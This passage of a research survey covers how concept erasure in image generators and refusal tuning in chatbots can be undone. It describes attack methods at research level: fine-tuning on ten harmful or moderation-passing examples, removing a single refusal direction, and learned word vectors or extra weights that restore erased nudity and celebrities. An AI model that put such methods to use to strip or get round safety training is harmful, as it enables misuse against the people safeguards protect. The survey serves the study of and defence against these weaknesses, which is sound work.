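| MACE | 4.2% | 39.1% | 4.5% | 3.3% |
| UCE | 0.1% | 0.4% | 2.3% | 3.0% |

The celebrity results are the most informative because pictures of other people can't teach a model what Andrew Garfield looks like. If the model can draw him again after training on them, his face must still have been in the weights. When Suriyakumar and colleagues used MACE to erase ten celebrities, 20 training steps on 250 pictures were enough to start bringing them back. The effect was weaker for Iron Man, a fictional character, who reappeared in 10% of pictures when ESD had been used to erase him and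 36.7% when EraseDiff had.

After fine-tuning, erased objects sometimes appeared unprompted. For example, a prompt for an aeroplane could produce a car, which the researchers had erased. This happened with four of the seven methods, including UCE. *Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models* (2024) found that harmless fine-tuning could also bring back harmful images, including in SDXL, a later version of Stable Diffusion.

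UCE's results in the table hardly changed after fine-tuning, yet it was the easiest method to get around with a new word in the tests by Lu and colleagues. Both results can hold because UCE redirects one particular name. Fine-tuning on other names does little to undo that redirection, and a new word avoids it altogether. An erasure can therefore survive ordinary fine-tuning even if the concept is still in the model.

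The two versions of ESD differ in a similar way. *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) found that fine-tuning on only 50 images brought golf balls back after ESD-u, while ESD-x was about four times as robust. This may be because standard fine-tuning updates the same weights as ESD-u and so can directly reverse its changes. But in the new-word test, ESD-x was about twice as vulnerable as ESD-u. Changes confined to cross-attention therefore seem harder to undo accidentally but easier to bypass deliberately.

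Suriyakumar and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation. They consider a simplified linear model in which unlearning has set the weights to zero in a subspace $\mathcal{C}$, the directions that represent the erased concept. Fine-tuning pushes the weights along directions in another subspace, $\mathcal{S}$. If $P_{\mathcal{C}}$ and $P_{\mathcal{S}}$ are the projections onto these subspaces, the part of the training gradient that falls in $\mathcal{C}$ has a size of at least

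$$2\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\sqrt{\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = \lambda_{\min}(P_{\mathcal{S}} P_{\mathcal{C}} P_{\mathcal{S}})$$

where $\alpha_t$ is the share of the original image left in the noisy one and $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue. They conclude that any overlap between the subspaces makes some return inevitable. The bound doesn't establish that much, because $\gamma$ is zero if even one direction in $\mathcal{S}$ has no overlap with $\mathcal{C}$. The model also assumes that unlearning really deleted the concept. Whatever fine-tuning then writes into $\mathcal{C}$ must come from the new pictures, so the theory doesn't explain how pictures of other people could restore Andrew Garfield's face.

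### Newer image models

Most of this evidence comes from Stable Diffusion models with a U-Net, but newer generators such as Flux and Stable Diffusion 3 use a transformer. *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026) notes that ESD and UCE don't apply directly to these newer models, which have no separate cross-attention layers and use an additional text encoder, T5. According to *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026), UCE-style edits to a transformer change the first layers that process the encoded prompt.

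Jiang, Fan and colleagues (2025) found in *Erased, But Not Forgotten* that erasure methods for Flux mainly suppress the model's attention to the word for the erased concept. They trained a small set of additional weights for 200 steps to restore that attention and steer the model towards the concept. The share of test prompts that produced nudity rose from 21.1% to 86.2% with one version of ESD and from 14.7% to 89.9% with another. ConceptPrune, which removes selected neurons, was the most resistant, at 72.5% after the training.

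Jiang and colleagues gave the original Flux model the same training, and its nudity rate rose from 44.0% to 100%. Because the attack pushes even an unerased model towards nudity, the erased models' results are best compared with that 100%, and they still come close to it. Styles were harder to restore. After the attack, a classifier ranked Van Gogh first for only 4% to 20% of the pictures, depending on the erasure method.

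Some attacks that work on Stable Diffusion fail on Flux for reasons unrelated to erasure. One of them, Ring-A-Bell, finds a direction in the text encoder that represents nudity and adds it to the prompt. In Stable Diffusion's encoder, the nearest words to this direction include "naked" and "topless". In T5, which Flux uses, they include "matter" and "taking", so adding the direction does little to steer the prompt toward nudity. *EraseAnything++* (2026), a newer erasure method built for transformers, reports lower recovery of erased concepts than ESD or MACE, including under the attack by Jiang and colleagues. All these attacks target the erased concept, so they don't show whether unrelated fine-tuning would bring it back in a transformer.

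### Which words still lead to the concept?

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Linear Geometry of Interpretable Tokens*, looked for the remaining routes from words to an erased concept. They kept the erased model fixed and used pictures of the concept to learn a new word vector, which had to be a mixture of existing ones:

$$v = \sum_i \alpha_i v_i, \qquad \alpha_i \ge 0$$

The $v_i$ are the vectors in the text encoder's table. After finding one mixture, Chen and colleagues removed its direction from every vector in the table and searched again, repeating this until they had five vectors at right angles to one another. These five span a subspace that still leads to the concept.

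With ESD, the attack raised the share of prompts that produced a church from 9.3% to 91.3%, and the share that produced Van Gogh's style from 5.8% to 81.0%. An attack counted as successful if any of the five vectors worked, so these figures somewhat overstate how well a single vector works. The words with the largest weights in each mixture are often recognisably related to the erased concept. For a garbage truck they included "dumpster" and "landfill", and for a church they included the Scottish word "kirk".

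The vectors also produced the concept more than 80% of the time in the original Stable Diffusion, so the erased models probably inherited the association between the vectors and the concept. *Prompt-Based Safety Guidance Is Ineffective for Unlearned Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) likewise found that a vector learned from an erased model could produce a harmful image in the original.

The word lists only partly explain how the concept survives. The table contains 49,408 vectors of 768 numbers each, so mixtures of them can represent many things, and a mixture that works may not be how the model stores the concept. Chen and colleagues don't claim that the subspace is unique or that it contains everything that remains.

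Their defence removes the subspace from every word vector:

$$v_i \leftarrow v_i - P v_i$$

where $P$ is the projection onto the subspace. This resembles what LEACE does to a language model's representations, but without LEACE's guarantee. Chen and colleagues removed 100 directions from a model in which ESD had erased nudity, then ran each attack again from scratch. Searched text prompts succeeded 4.6% of the time instead of 51.1%, and new mixtures 42.3% instead of 97.6%. Picture quality fell slightly.

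The defence did much less against a word vector that didn't have to be a mixture, lowering its success rate only from 85.1% to 75.7%. Removing more directions lowered the rate to 8.9%, but increasingly damaged other pictures. The developers would also have to filter every new vector a user supplied, which they can't do once people have downloaded the model. The defence doesn't change the U-Net, so it blocks routes to the concept without removing the model's ability to draw it.

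Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, tested that ability more directly by adding a signal inside the U-Net. They compared the original model's activations on matched prompts, such as one for a cat and one for a dog in the same scene. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into separate features, to find features that responded to the cat but weakened after erasure. Finally, they added a fixed combination of 30 such features to the erased model's activations while it generated new scenes.

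Shi and colleagues tried this on 67 pairs of a concept and an erasure method. In 40 of them, the concept returned clearly more often than with a random combination of features. These included 26 of the 28 pairs for objects and nudity, but only 14 of the 39 for styles and copyrighted characters or logos. The total of 40 is biased upward because they tried two ways of choosing where to add the signal and counted the better result on the same test scenes.

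After UCE erased cats, the detector found a cat in 76% of the first set of pictures but in only 7 of 48 from a new test. Random features produced no cats. The "cat" signal comes from the original model and can make a cat appear even when the prompt doesn't mention one. The experiment therefore shows that an erased model can often still turn this signal into a cat, but not how much information about cats the erased model has kept.

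### How images compare with language

Erased celebrities returned much as unlearned facts did in Deeb and Roger's work on language models, where fine-tuning on some of the facts restored others. In both cases, the training data didn't contain what came back. Similarly, questions about other invented authors brought back forgotten names. Training a model to respond normally to one name seems to help it respond normally to others that the same removal had suppressed.

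UCE is comparable to fact editing because it computes new weights with the same formula as MEMIT. A learned input bypasses both, whether it is a new word for an image model or a trained prefix for a language model. Unrelated fine-tuning seldom restores the original content after either kind of edit. Celebrities erased with UCE stayed hidden, and when fine-tuning eroded edits made by ROME, a method closely related to MEMIT, the old answer usually stayed unlikely.

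Gradient ascent was the most thorough method in Lu and colleagues' tests on image models, but in language models it left celebrity facts that a little fine-tuning could restore. Lu and colleagues used different attacks and never fine-tuned the erased image models. Doing so might reveal that gradient ascent had left more behind than their tests could detect.

Recovery is also harder to tell from new learning in image models than in language models. A tester can fine-tune a language model on related facts without revealing the answer, but a picture of a church always shows what a church looks like. Faces are a useful exception, because one person's face shows little about another's.

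ESD's training objective has only a forget term, yet nearly all the celebrities it had erased could be generated again. Deeb and Roger found similar results for language models, so a removal can be easy to reverse even when the objective has no retain term.

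## How easily is trained refusal undone?

Ten training examples can be enough to make a chatbot answer most of the harmful requests it used to refuse. Ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken refusal, although the effect ranges from almost nothing to a near-total loss of refusal, depending on the model and the training. Because refusal tuning leaves the model's knowledge in place, an attack only has to bring back the tendency to answer.

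### What refusal tuning leaves alone

*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) tested two chat models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, on two forms of the WMDP questions on hazardous science. In the open form, the models had to write an answer, and the researchers asked each question eight or ten times to measure how often the models refused. In the multiple-choice form, the models only had to pick a letter, and they almost never refused. They were about as accurate on questions they had refused in the open form as on those they had never refused.

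Picking one of four options takes less knowledge than writing an answer, so this result doesn't prove that the models could have answered in full. But it suggests that refusal tuning had not selectively removed the facts behind the refused questions. It also means that WMDP scores, which come from multiple-choice questions, measure a model's knowledge rather than whether it would refuse.

### How little training it takes

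Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned two chatbots, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama 2 7B Chat, on small sets of harmful requests with harmful answers. They also fine-tuned the models on ordinary instruction datasets. They then tested the models on 330 other harmful requests in 11 categories. GPT-4 graded the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5, and the table shows the share of answers graded 5 before and after fine-tuning.

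| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 2 7B Chat |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% to 88.8% | 0.3% to 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% to 91.8% | 0.3% to 80.0% |
| Alpaca (everyday instructions) | 5.5% to 31.8% | 0.3% to 16.1% |
| Dolly (everyday instructions) | 4.5% to 23.9% | 0.6% to 12.1% |

The starting rates differ because each dataset came with its own system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation.

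Ten examples cannot contain the answers to 330 other requests, so nearly all the knowledge in the answers must have come from earlier training. New learning is therefore a much smaller concern here than it was with pictures of churches. However, GPT-4 graded how badly the answers broke the companies' usage policies, so the figures measure how readily the models answered, not whether the answers were correct or useful.

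Qi and colleagues also wrote ten examples with no openly harmful content, and OpenAI's moderation tool flagged none of them. Fine-tuning on these examples raised the rate to as much as 87.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 72.1% for Llama 2. A company that sells fine-tuning therefore can't protect refusal just by screening its customers' data, and the same is true of unlearning.

### The first few words of a reply

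One reason for this fragility is that refusal tuning mostly changes how a reply begins. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that Llama 2 7B Chat opened 96.1% of its replies to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". A language model writes one token at a time, so the probability of a harmful reply $h$ to a request $x$ is a product:

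$$p_\theta(h|x) = p_\theta(h_1|x)\; p_\theta(h_{>1}|x, h_1)$$

where $h_1$ is the first token and $h_{>1}$ is the rest. Training can bring the product close to zero by reducing the first factor alone. The second factor, the probability of continuing a harmful reply that has already begun, can stay as high as before.

Standard training does little to reduce the second factor. People who write example refusals don't begin them with half of a harmful answer. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal rarely starts a harmful reply, so training rarely penalises it for continuing one. In the two-term objective, half-finished harmful replies are in neither the forget set nor the retain set.

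Qi and colleagues checked this by comparing the chat model's predictions with those of the pretrained model it came from. Over the text of harmful answers, the two models differed much more on the first few tokens than on later ones. Given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the chat model produced harmful content in 42.1% of cases, and given the first 40, it did so in 57.0%. The pretrained model, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2.1% when its reply had to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot".

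Fine-tuning also changes the opening of a response most. Fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples raised a model's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 22.4% after two training steps and to 87.9% after six, and the model's predictions changed most at the first few tokens. In another experiment, the rate rose to 88.9% with ordinary training but only to 4.6% when the researchers limited how much the model's predictions for the early tokens could change. Both 87.9% and 88.9% exceed the pretrained model's 68.6%, so the fine-tuning did more than cancel the refusal training. The pretrained model's rate was probably lower because it had never learned to follow instructions.

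The opening of a reply only partly explains why refusal is easily undone. Qi and colleagues also trained Llama 2 to return to a refusal partway through a harmful reply. When a reply began with five harmful tokens, the trained model continued harmfully in 2.8% of cases, down from 42.1%. Fine-tuning on harmful examples could still undo its refusals, so a model that can refuse at any point in a reply can lose that behaviour quickly.

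More recent work suggests that standard preference training still has this weakness. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), a version of DPO that presents the training examples in stages suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO between tokens 20 and 100 of a reply. However, *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that a model's internal signal of harm becomes clearer as a harmful reply gets longer, at least when researchers read the activations at the marker that opens the assistant's turn. A model can therefore represent its own reply as harmful and still continue it.

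### One direction in the activations

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with between 1.8 billion and 72 billion weights. From 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests, they estimated a single direction in each model's activations along which the two kinds of request differ on average. Removing this direction stopped the models from refusing most harmful requests, while strengthening it made them refuse harmless ones. For example, Gemma 7B refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

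Removing the direction hardly affected what the models knew. Llama 3 70B's score fell from 79.9% to 79.8% on the MMLU exam questions and from 91.2% to 90.8% on a set of mathematics problems. Only TruthfulQA scores fell consistently, by 1.0 to 3.5 points for the largest model in each family. That test includes questions about conspiracies and stereotypes, which are close to the topics chatbots refuse to discuss.

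The effect on refusal was less uniform. On 159 harmful requests, removing the direction raised the success rate for Qwen 7B from 7.0% to 79.2%. For Llama 2 7B, the rate reached 79.9% without the model's usual system prompt but only 22.6% with it. That prompt contains safety instructions, so Llama 2 may have ways of avoiding harmful answers that don't depend on this direction.

Later research also suggests that refusal involves more than a single direction. *Minionese* (2026) summarises two studies from 2025. One found a cone of directions, each of which can control refusal. The other found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, so a model can still represent a request as harmful after a jailbreak has suppressed the refusal. *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) reports that safety features in the middle layers stay active when an attack succeeds. *There Is More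 to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) found different directions for 11 categories of refusal, including refusals based on safety and on the model's own limitations. But pushing the activations along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones.

Arditi and colleagues therefore seem to have found one effective way to control refusal, not the whole mechanism behind it. They call the work an existence proof and say that the direction might represent something like "harm" or "danger".

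The refusal direction helps explain why models refused so few of the WMDP questions in multiple-choice form. Epifantsev and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between this direction and Llama 3.1's activations. It was about 0.11 to 0.12 for open questions that the model mostly refused, but about 0.035 for the same questions with answer options, close to the 0.03 for harmless text. Disabling ten attention heads that help the model pick a letter raised the probability of a word that starts a refusal from under 1% to about 5%. Choosing an answer seems to compete with refusing, although the effect is small and was weaker in Qwen3.

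### Does refusal depend on a few components?

Researchers have also asked which parts of the network produce the refusal direction in its activations. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) cites evidence that 50 attention heads account for refusal in Llama models, that 5% of neurons can have over 90% of the effect, and that changing a single neuron can be enough to bypass refusal. By contrast, *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026) finds that it takes 28% to 48% of the components that feed into a refusal direction to reproduce 88% to 101% of the effect of steering a model along that direction.

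These results can all be right because a process that needs many parts, like a car's motion, can fail when just one is removed. An attacker therefore only has to find one part that refusal needs.

The choice of training method affects how concentrated refusal is. Nguyen and colleagues used three methods to teach each of three pretrained models to refuse: ordinary supervised training, supervised training with written reasoning about why a request was safe or harmful, and ORPO, a form of preference training. The table shows how often the resulting models gave harmful answers to 2,000 adversarial prompts.

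| Model | Before training | Supervised | Supervised with reasoning | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.5% | 47.8% | 45.3% | 21.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 59.1% | 44.2% | 38.6% | 3.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 51.2% | 35.3% | 36.6% | 18.8% |

Nguyen and colleagues then swapped activations between harmful and harmless prompts to see which components affected refusal. In Llama after supervised training, a single attention head had the largest effect, and it worked against refusal. After training with reasoning, one MLP near the end of the network dominated, and after ORPO the effect was spread over several MLPs. In Gemma, supervised training and ORPO both spread refusal fairly evenly over the components tested, while training with reasoning made it uneven. In Qwen, MLPs dominated after every training method.

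The Gemma results suggest that how concentrated refusal is doesn't determine how easily prompts get past it. Two methods spread refusal evenly, but attacks succeeded 44.2% of the time after training with one and 3.4% after training with the other. The comparison between methods is also imperfect because ORPO needed paired answers, so Nguyen and colleagues trained it on a different set of prompts. They did not fine-tune the finished models further, so it remains unclear whether spreading refusal out would protect it against further fine-tuning.

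Nguyen and colleagues describe a trilemma, in which no method they tested produced refusal that was at once spread over many components, separate from general ability and correctable by small edits. For example, ORPO made Gemma robust, but the model also refused 31.6% of harmless prompts designed to look harmful. In Llama after supervised training, pushing the activations towards refusal reduced accuracy on a set of MMLU questions from 35.5% to zero. They tested only three methods and models of one size, so the trilemma may not hold more generally. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) shows that training can at least leave a model with several working refusal directions. In each of three models, it found four to six directions that could each induce strong refusal alone.

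### Reasoning models and the start of the answer

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, so there are more points at which refusal can fail. In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) used a probe to estimate the probability of refusal from a model's activations. In several models with weak safety training, including two trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, the estimate rose as the model reasoned about a harmful request, levelled off, then fell sharply over the last few tokens, at the fixed marker that closes the reasoning. Better-aligned models, such as Phi-4-Reasoning and Qwen3-Thinking, showed little or no drop.

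However, the probe may detect harmful content rather than an intention to refuse, because Yin and colleagues trained it on refusals of harmful requests and normal replies to harmless ones. If so, the high estimate during the reasoning would show only that the model had recognised the harm.

The experiment on attention heads is stronger evidence because it changed what the models did. A small share of heads reduced refusal at the closing marker, and disabling about 3% of the heads brought the success rate of attacks below 10%. Fine-tuning on 700 selected safety examples also reduced their success rate on one set of harmful requests from about 32% to 5% or less in the two DeepSeek-based models. Refusal was therefore easy to restore. In these models, refusal drops immediately before the first word of the answer, the point where refusal tuning has most of its effect in ordinary chatbots.

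### What ordinary fine-tuning disturbs

If refusal occupies only a few directions, unrelated fine-tuning should almost always miss it. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) sets out this argument before rejecting it. Suppose that fine-tuning moves a model's $n$ weights in a random direction $g$ of length 1, and that refusal depends on $d$ directions among the weights. If $P$ is the projection onto those directions, the share of the movement that affects refusal is roughly

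$$\|P g\|^2 \approx \frac{d}{n}$$

Ten directions are only about one part in 800 million of a space with eight billion weights, so a random change would barely move the weights along them. Ordinary fine-tuning does weaken refusal, so its changes can't be random in this way. A plausible reason is that ordinary training examples show the model answering straight away, which makes helpful openings more likely for harmful requests too.

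Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, trained models on just 100 ordinary examples. Before this training, the models gave harmful answers to almost no requests. Afterwards they gave them to as many as 85.7%, while their accuracy on science questions fell by only about 10%. Randomly chosen examples, and those whose training signal conflicted least with safety, did damage comparable to that of the few unusual, high-conflict examples that earlier work had blamed.

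Guo and colleagues looked for the cause in how sensitive refusal is to small changes in the weights. They calculated a sharpness for each block of weights:

$$A = \lambda_{\max}\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i s_i^{\top}\right), \qquad s_i = \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y_i|x_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is a harmful request, $y_i$ is a refusal and $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue. $A$ is large if a small change to the weights, in the worst direction, would greatly change the probability of the refusal. After fine-tuning, sharpness in the last layer's MLP rose by a factor of 11.2 for refusals and 1.2 for answers to science questions. Guo and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning disrupts a narrow route from recognising harm to refusing. But the gradient $s_i$ also tends to grow when a refusal becomes less likely, so some of the increase may be a result of the collapse of refusal rather than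 its cause.

The logit lens gives clearer evidence. In the fine-tuned model, the signal for refusing still grew from layer to layer, but the signal for complying grew earlier and ended up stronger. Guo and colleagues also report that a few safety examples restored refusal, and that making replies begin with a refusal halved the success rate without any training. They take the second result as evidence that the model's safety representations had survived. This evidence is weak because the same kind of opening made pretrained models refuse in 2024 experiments by Qi and colleagues, and those models had no safety training.

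The size of the damage varies widely. In the 2024 experiments, fine-tuning on a dataset of conversation summaries raised Llama 2's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 23.4%, but Gemma's only from 1.8% to 2.0%. The 85.7% figure is the worst case Guo and colleagues found. The model they analysed most closely had learned to refuse from a research dataset, which may have given it weaker refusal than a company's full safety training would. In 2023, Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on ordinary data generally did more harm with larger training steps and smaller batches.

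Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, tracked the refusal directions themselves while fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on ten harmful examples. They described the directions by a set of $k$ perpendicular vectors, $B_0$ before fine-tuning and $B_t$ at a later point, and measured how far the set had turned:

$$\text{Drift} = 1 - \frac{1}{k}\|B_0^{\top} B_t\|_*$$

The norm $\|\cdot\|_*$ adds up the singular values, so the drift is 0 if both sets span the same space and 1 if the spaces are at right angles. The drift grew throughout training, and harmful requests activated the original directions less and less. By the end, 69% to 75% of attacks succeeded, depending on the test.

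This seems to conflict with the finding that the refusal signal survives, possibly because the two studies measured different things. Guo and colleagues read the signal as words, whereas Asif and Amiri compared activations with the original directions. A signal can move to new directions and still favour the same words. The training data also differed. Harmful examples directly teach the model to comply, so they may shift the refusal signal more than ordinary examples do.

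### Two senses of "shallow"

Researchers call both refusal tuning and unlearning "shallow", usually in different senses. For refusal tuning, they mean that the change is narrow, either because it mainly affects the start of a reply or because it depends on few directions or components. For unlearning, they mean that the knowledge is still in the weights. There is evidence that each technique can be shallow in both senses.

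| Sense | Evidence from refusal tuning | Evidence from unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow: early in the reply | Llama 2 often continued a harmful answer after its first five tokens | Given the opening phrase of an answer, a model supplied the "forgotten" name about 90% of the time |
| Narrow: few directions or components | Removing one direction stopped most refusals | Removing one direction restored most of the lost biology knowledge |
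| Knowledge left in the weights | Models picked the right answers to questions they otherwise refused | Fine-tuning on some facts restored others |

A change can be shallow in one sense but not the other. Training a version of Llama 2 to refuse partway through a reply made its refusal deeper in the first sense, but the training was not meant to remove the model's knowledge of the subject.

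## Why is the boundary of a removal both too narrow and too wide?

A removal can meet both of its requirements exactly and still have a boundary that is too narrow in some places and too wide in others. For example, a made-up model receives two numbers, multiplies each by a weight and adds the results. Its weights start at (1, 1). The developers want the output for the forget input (1, 0) to fall from 1 to 0, and the output for the retain input (0.6, 0.8) to stay at 1.4.

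The first demand is met only if the first weight is 0. The second then requires 0.8 times the second weight to equal 1.4, so the only new weights that meet both demands are (0, 1.75). The table adds two inputs that the developers did not list.

| Input | Role | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | Forget input | 1 | 0 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | Retain input | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| (0.8, 0.6) | Unlisted paraphrase of the forget input | 1.4 | 1.05 |
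| (0, 1) | Unlisted harmless neighbour | 1 | 1.75 |

The boundary is too narrow because the paraphrase loses only a quarter of its output, and too wide because the neighbour's output rises by three quarters. A two-term loss computed on the two listed inputs would still be zero.

The retain demand contributes to both errors. If the forget demand were the only one, the smallest change would be to set the first weight to 0 and leave the second at 1. The paraphrase's output would then fall to 0.6 and the neighbour's would stay at 1. But the retain input's output would fall to 0.8, and raising the second weight to correct this would also raise the paraphrase's output and push the neighbour's above 1. The paraphrase, (0.8, 0.6), lies closer to the retain input than to the forget input, so only a person who knows what the inputs mean would group it with the forget input.

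A real model has billions of weights, so many different changes fit the listed examples and some of them may draw the boundary well.

### Edits that ignore the word "not"

Both errors can appear in the same edited model. In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested nine editing methods, including MEMIT and AlphaEdit, on two chat models. They made 2,000 edits from each of four collections of facts. One edit changed Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English.

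They then had the edited models complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". A model that had learned the new fact should not answer "English". In another test, the models had to label the new fact true or false. The table shows the results for MEMIT on Qwen 2.5 7B.

| Collection of facts | New answer to the direct question | New answer after "not" | New fact judged true |
|---|---|---|---|
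| Multi-CounterFact | 93.4% | 72.2% | 37.3% |
| ZsRE | 96.5% | 88.5% | 48.8% |
| MQuAKE | 69.9% | 45.6% | 14.9% |
| WikiCounterFact | 58.0% | 14.8% | 13.6% |

The edit is too wide when the model says "English" even after "not", and too narrow when the model says "English" but calls the same fact false.

MEMIT's edits act at the last word of the subject, here "Darrieux", which may explain the first error. A language model processes text from left to right, so its vector for that word is the same whether the next words are "is" or "is not". The least-squares sum also contains nothing about the words that follow. Liu and colleagues suspect that the edits simply tie the name to the new answer. To check, they made edits with negated sentences, such as "is not English", and then asked the ordinary question. After MEMIT edits, Llama 3 8B still gave the negated answer in 81.5% of the Multi-CounterFact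 cases.

Their abstract's claim that the methods collapse under negation is too strong. On WikiCounterFact, Llama 3 gave the new answer after "not" in only 4% to 8% of cases, whichever method they used. Language models also have trouble with negation in general, so some of these errors may not come from editing. Darrieux's real mother tongue is French, so a model that retains this fact could correctly answer "English" after "not". The true-or-false test has exceptions too. With EMMET, a relative of MEMIT, Qwen gave the new answer to only 38.2% of the direct MQuAKE questions but classified 74.1% of the new facts as true.

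Edits also tend to leave related facts unchanged when those facts should change too. If an edit moves a company to another country, for example, the model should also change its answer about which currency the company pays its staff in. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work in which edited models often failed questions that combine several facts. This is unsurprising given the editing objective, because the forget set doesn't include the consequences of an edit, and the retain term preserves the old answers where those consequences resemble the retain inputs. An edit can also revert when a prompt mentions the old answer, which is another sign that the boundary is too narrow.

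### Forgetting everything called Challenger

Unlearning does the most collateral damage to knowledge close to the forget set. In *What Should LLMs Forget*, Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) measured how far each retain question's activations were from those for the forget set. The closer a question was, the more the model's answer deteriorated after unlearning.

Xu and colleagues used their method, KARU, to make Llama 3 8B unlearn facts about famous people. In the version that unlearned the most, the model's score on neighbouring facts fell from 87.6 to 71.1, where 100 means its answers contained every word of the correct ones. Its accuracy on MMLU, a more general set of exam questions, fell only from 63.3% to 63.0%.

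*Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* describes unlearning as a problem of "asymmetric generalization". The forget set is a short list of facts, but the model has to stop revealing them under any wording while keeping everything else it knows. So in practice, the retain examples determine how far the forgetting spreads.

To test this, the researchers made Llama 3.2 3B unlearn the 1986 Challenger disaster. As is common in the field, they first used direct questions about the disaster as the forget set and questions about related topics as the retain set. They then tested the model on four other kinds of question. The first kind, reverse questions, gives the fact and asks for the event, such as which space shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff. The second asks about the shuttle's earlier history. The third has the same form as a forget question (how many seconds Usain Bolt took to run 100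 metres), and the fourth shares a word with one (the depth of Challenger Deep, a place on the ocean floor).

| Method | Disaster, direct | Disaster, reverse | Shuttle's other history | Same form | Same word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 92% | 100% | 44% | 36% | 70% |
| Gradient difference | 0% | 8% | 0% | 6% | 42% |
| NPO | 16% | 92% | 16% | 26% | 58% |
| RMU | 4% | 100% | 0% | 34% | 56% |

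The first two columns give the share of facts that the model revealed under at least one wording, so lower is better. The other columns give ordinary accuracy, which should have stayed the same.

RMU made both errors in an extreme form, and for the same reason. It disrupted the model whenever the capitalised word "Challenger" appeared, but not when "challenger" appeared in lower case. The model therefore answered a reverse question, which doesn't contain the name, but failed on a question about the shuttle's first flight, which does. It also failed when asked which letter is the first to appear twice in the word "Challenger", repeating the word "Answer" where the original model had correctly answered L.

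Names can trigger refusals in the same way. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (Au, Kurmanji and colleagues, 2026) describes models that should refuse questions about one pair of names, but also refuse questions about other pairs that include one of those names.

### Is a foal a horse?

Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, argue that image erasure must do some collateral damage whenever concepts overlap inside the model. They recorded Stable Diffusion's activations at one layer, halfway through drawing a picture. The activations that lead to pictures of horses form a region, and the researchers estimated the share of that region, $\kappa$, that lies very close to activations for other concepts. It was 0.81 for horses, 0.89 for dogs and 0.27 for castles. They then derived a lower limit on the damage:

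$$\gamma \ge \frac{\kappa\,(1-\varepsilon)}{L}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the highest probability with which any prompt still produces the erased concept, and $\gamma$ is the average distance that activations move for prompts about other concepts. $L$ limits how quickly the probability of drawing a concept can change as the activations move.

If a prompt used to produce a horse almost every time and now does so with a probability of at most $\varepsilon$, its activations must have moved by at least about $(1-\varepsilon)/L$. A share $\kappa$ of the horse region also belongs to other concepts, such as donkeys, so the activations for those concepts must move too. Therefore, if $\kappa$ is above zero, no method can remove horses completely and leave everything else unchanged.

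The second step depends on strong assumptions. It assumes that the erasure moves every activation in the horse region, including any that came from a prompt about donkeys. This would be false if the erasure used information from elsewhere in the network to separate the two animals. The step also assumes that the overlap, which is a share of the horse region, covers a similar share of the prompts about other concepts. Wang and colleagues checked how activations move under six existing methods, so the limit may describe current methods well without applying to every possible one. The limit also concerns activations rather than pictures, and a given movement may harm the pictures more or less.

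The tests covered 13 methods and five concepts: dogs, bears, horses, cats and castles. Indirect prompts suggest a concept without naming it, as "a jockey at the racetrack" suggests a horse. The original model drew the concept for 58.7% of these prompts. The last column compares each erased model's accuracy on related concepts with the original model's.

| Method | Concept absent when named | Concept drawn from indirect prompts | Related concepts kept |
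|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 80.6% | 10.5% | 88.6% |
| SEOT | 82.6% | 24.5% | 85.1% |
| AdvUnlearn | 98.5% | 9.0% | 71.5% |
| RECE | 99.4% | 3.0% | 56.1% |
| SLD | 99.6% | 0.5% | 58.8% |
| STEREO | 99.8% | 3.5% | 18.0% |

SEOT and SLD intervene during image generation without changing the model's weights, but they face the same trade-off. None of the 13 methods removed the named concept more than 90% of the time while keeping more than 80% of related concepts.

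Some of this damage is avoidable despite the overlap, however. SalUn and TRUST, a newer method that trains only the neurons most associated with the concept, removed the named concept about equally often (93.7% and 94.2%), but TRUST kept 76.4% of the related concepts, compared with 58.4% for SalUn.

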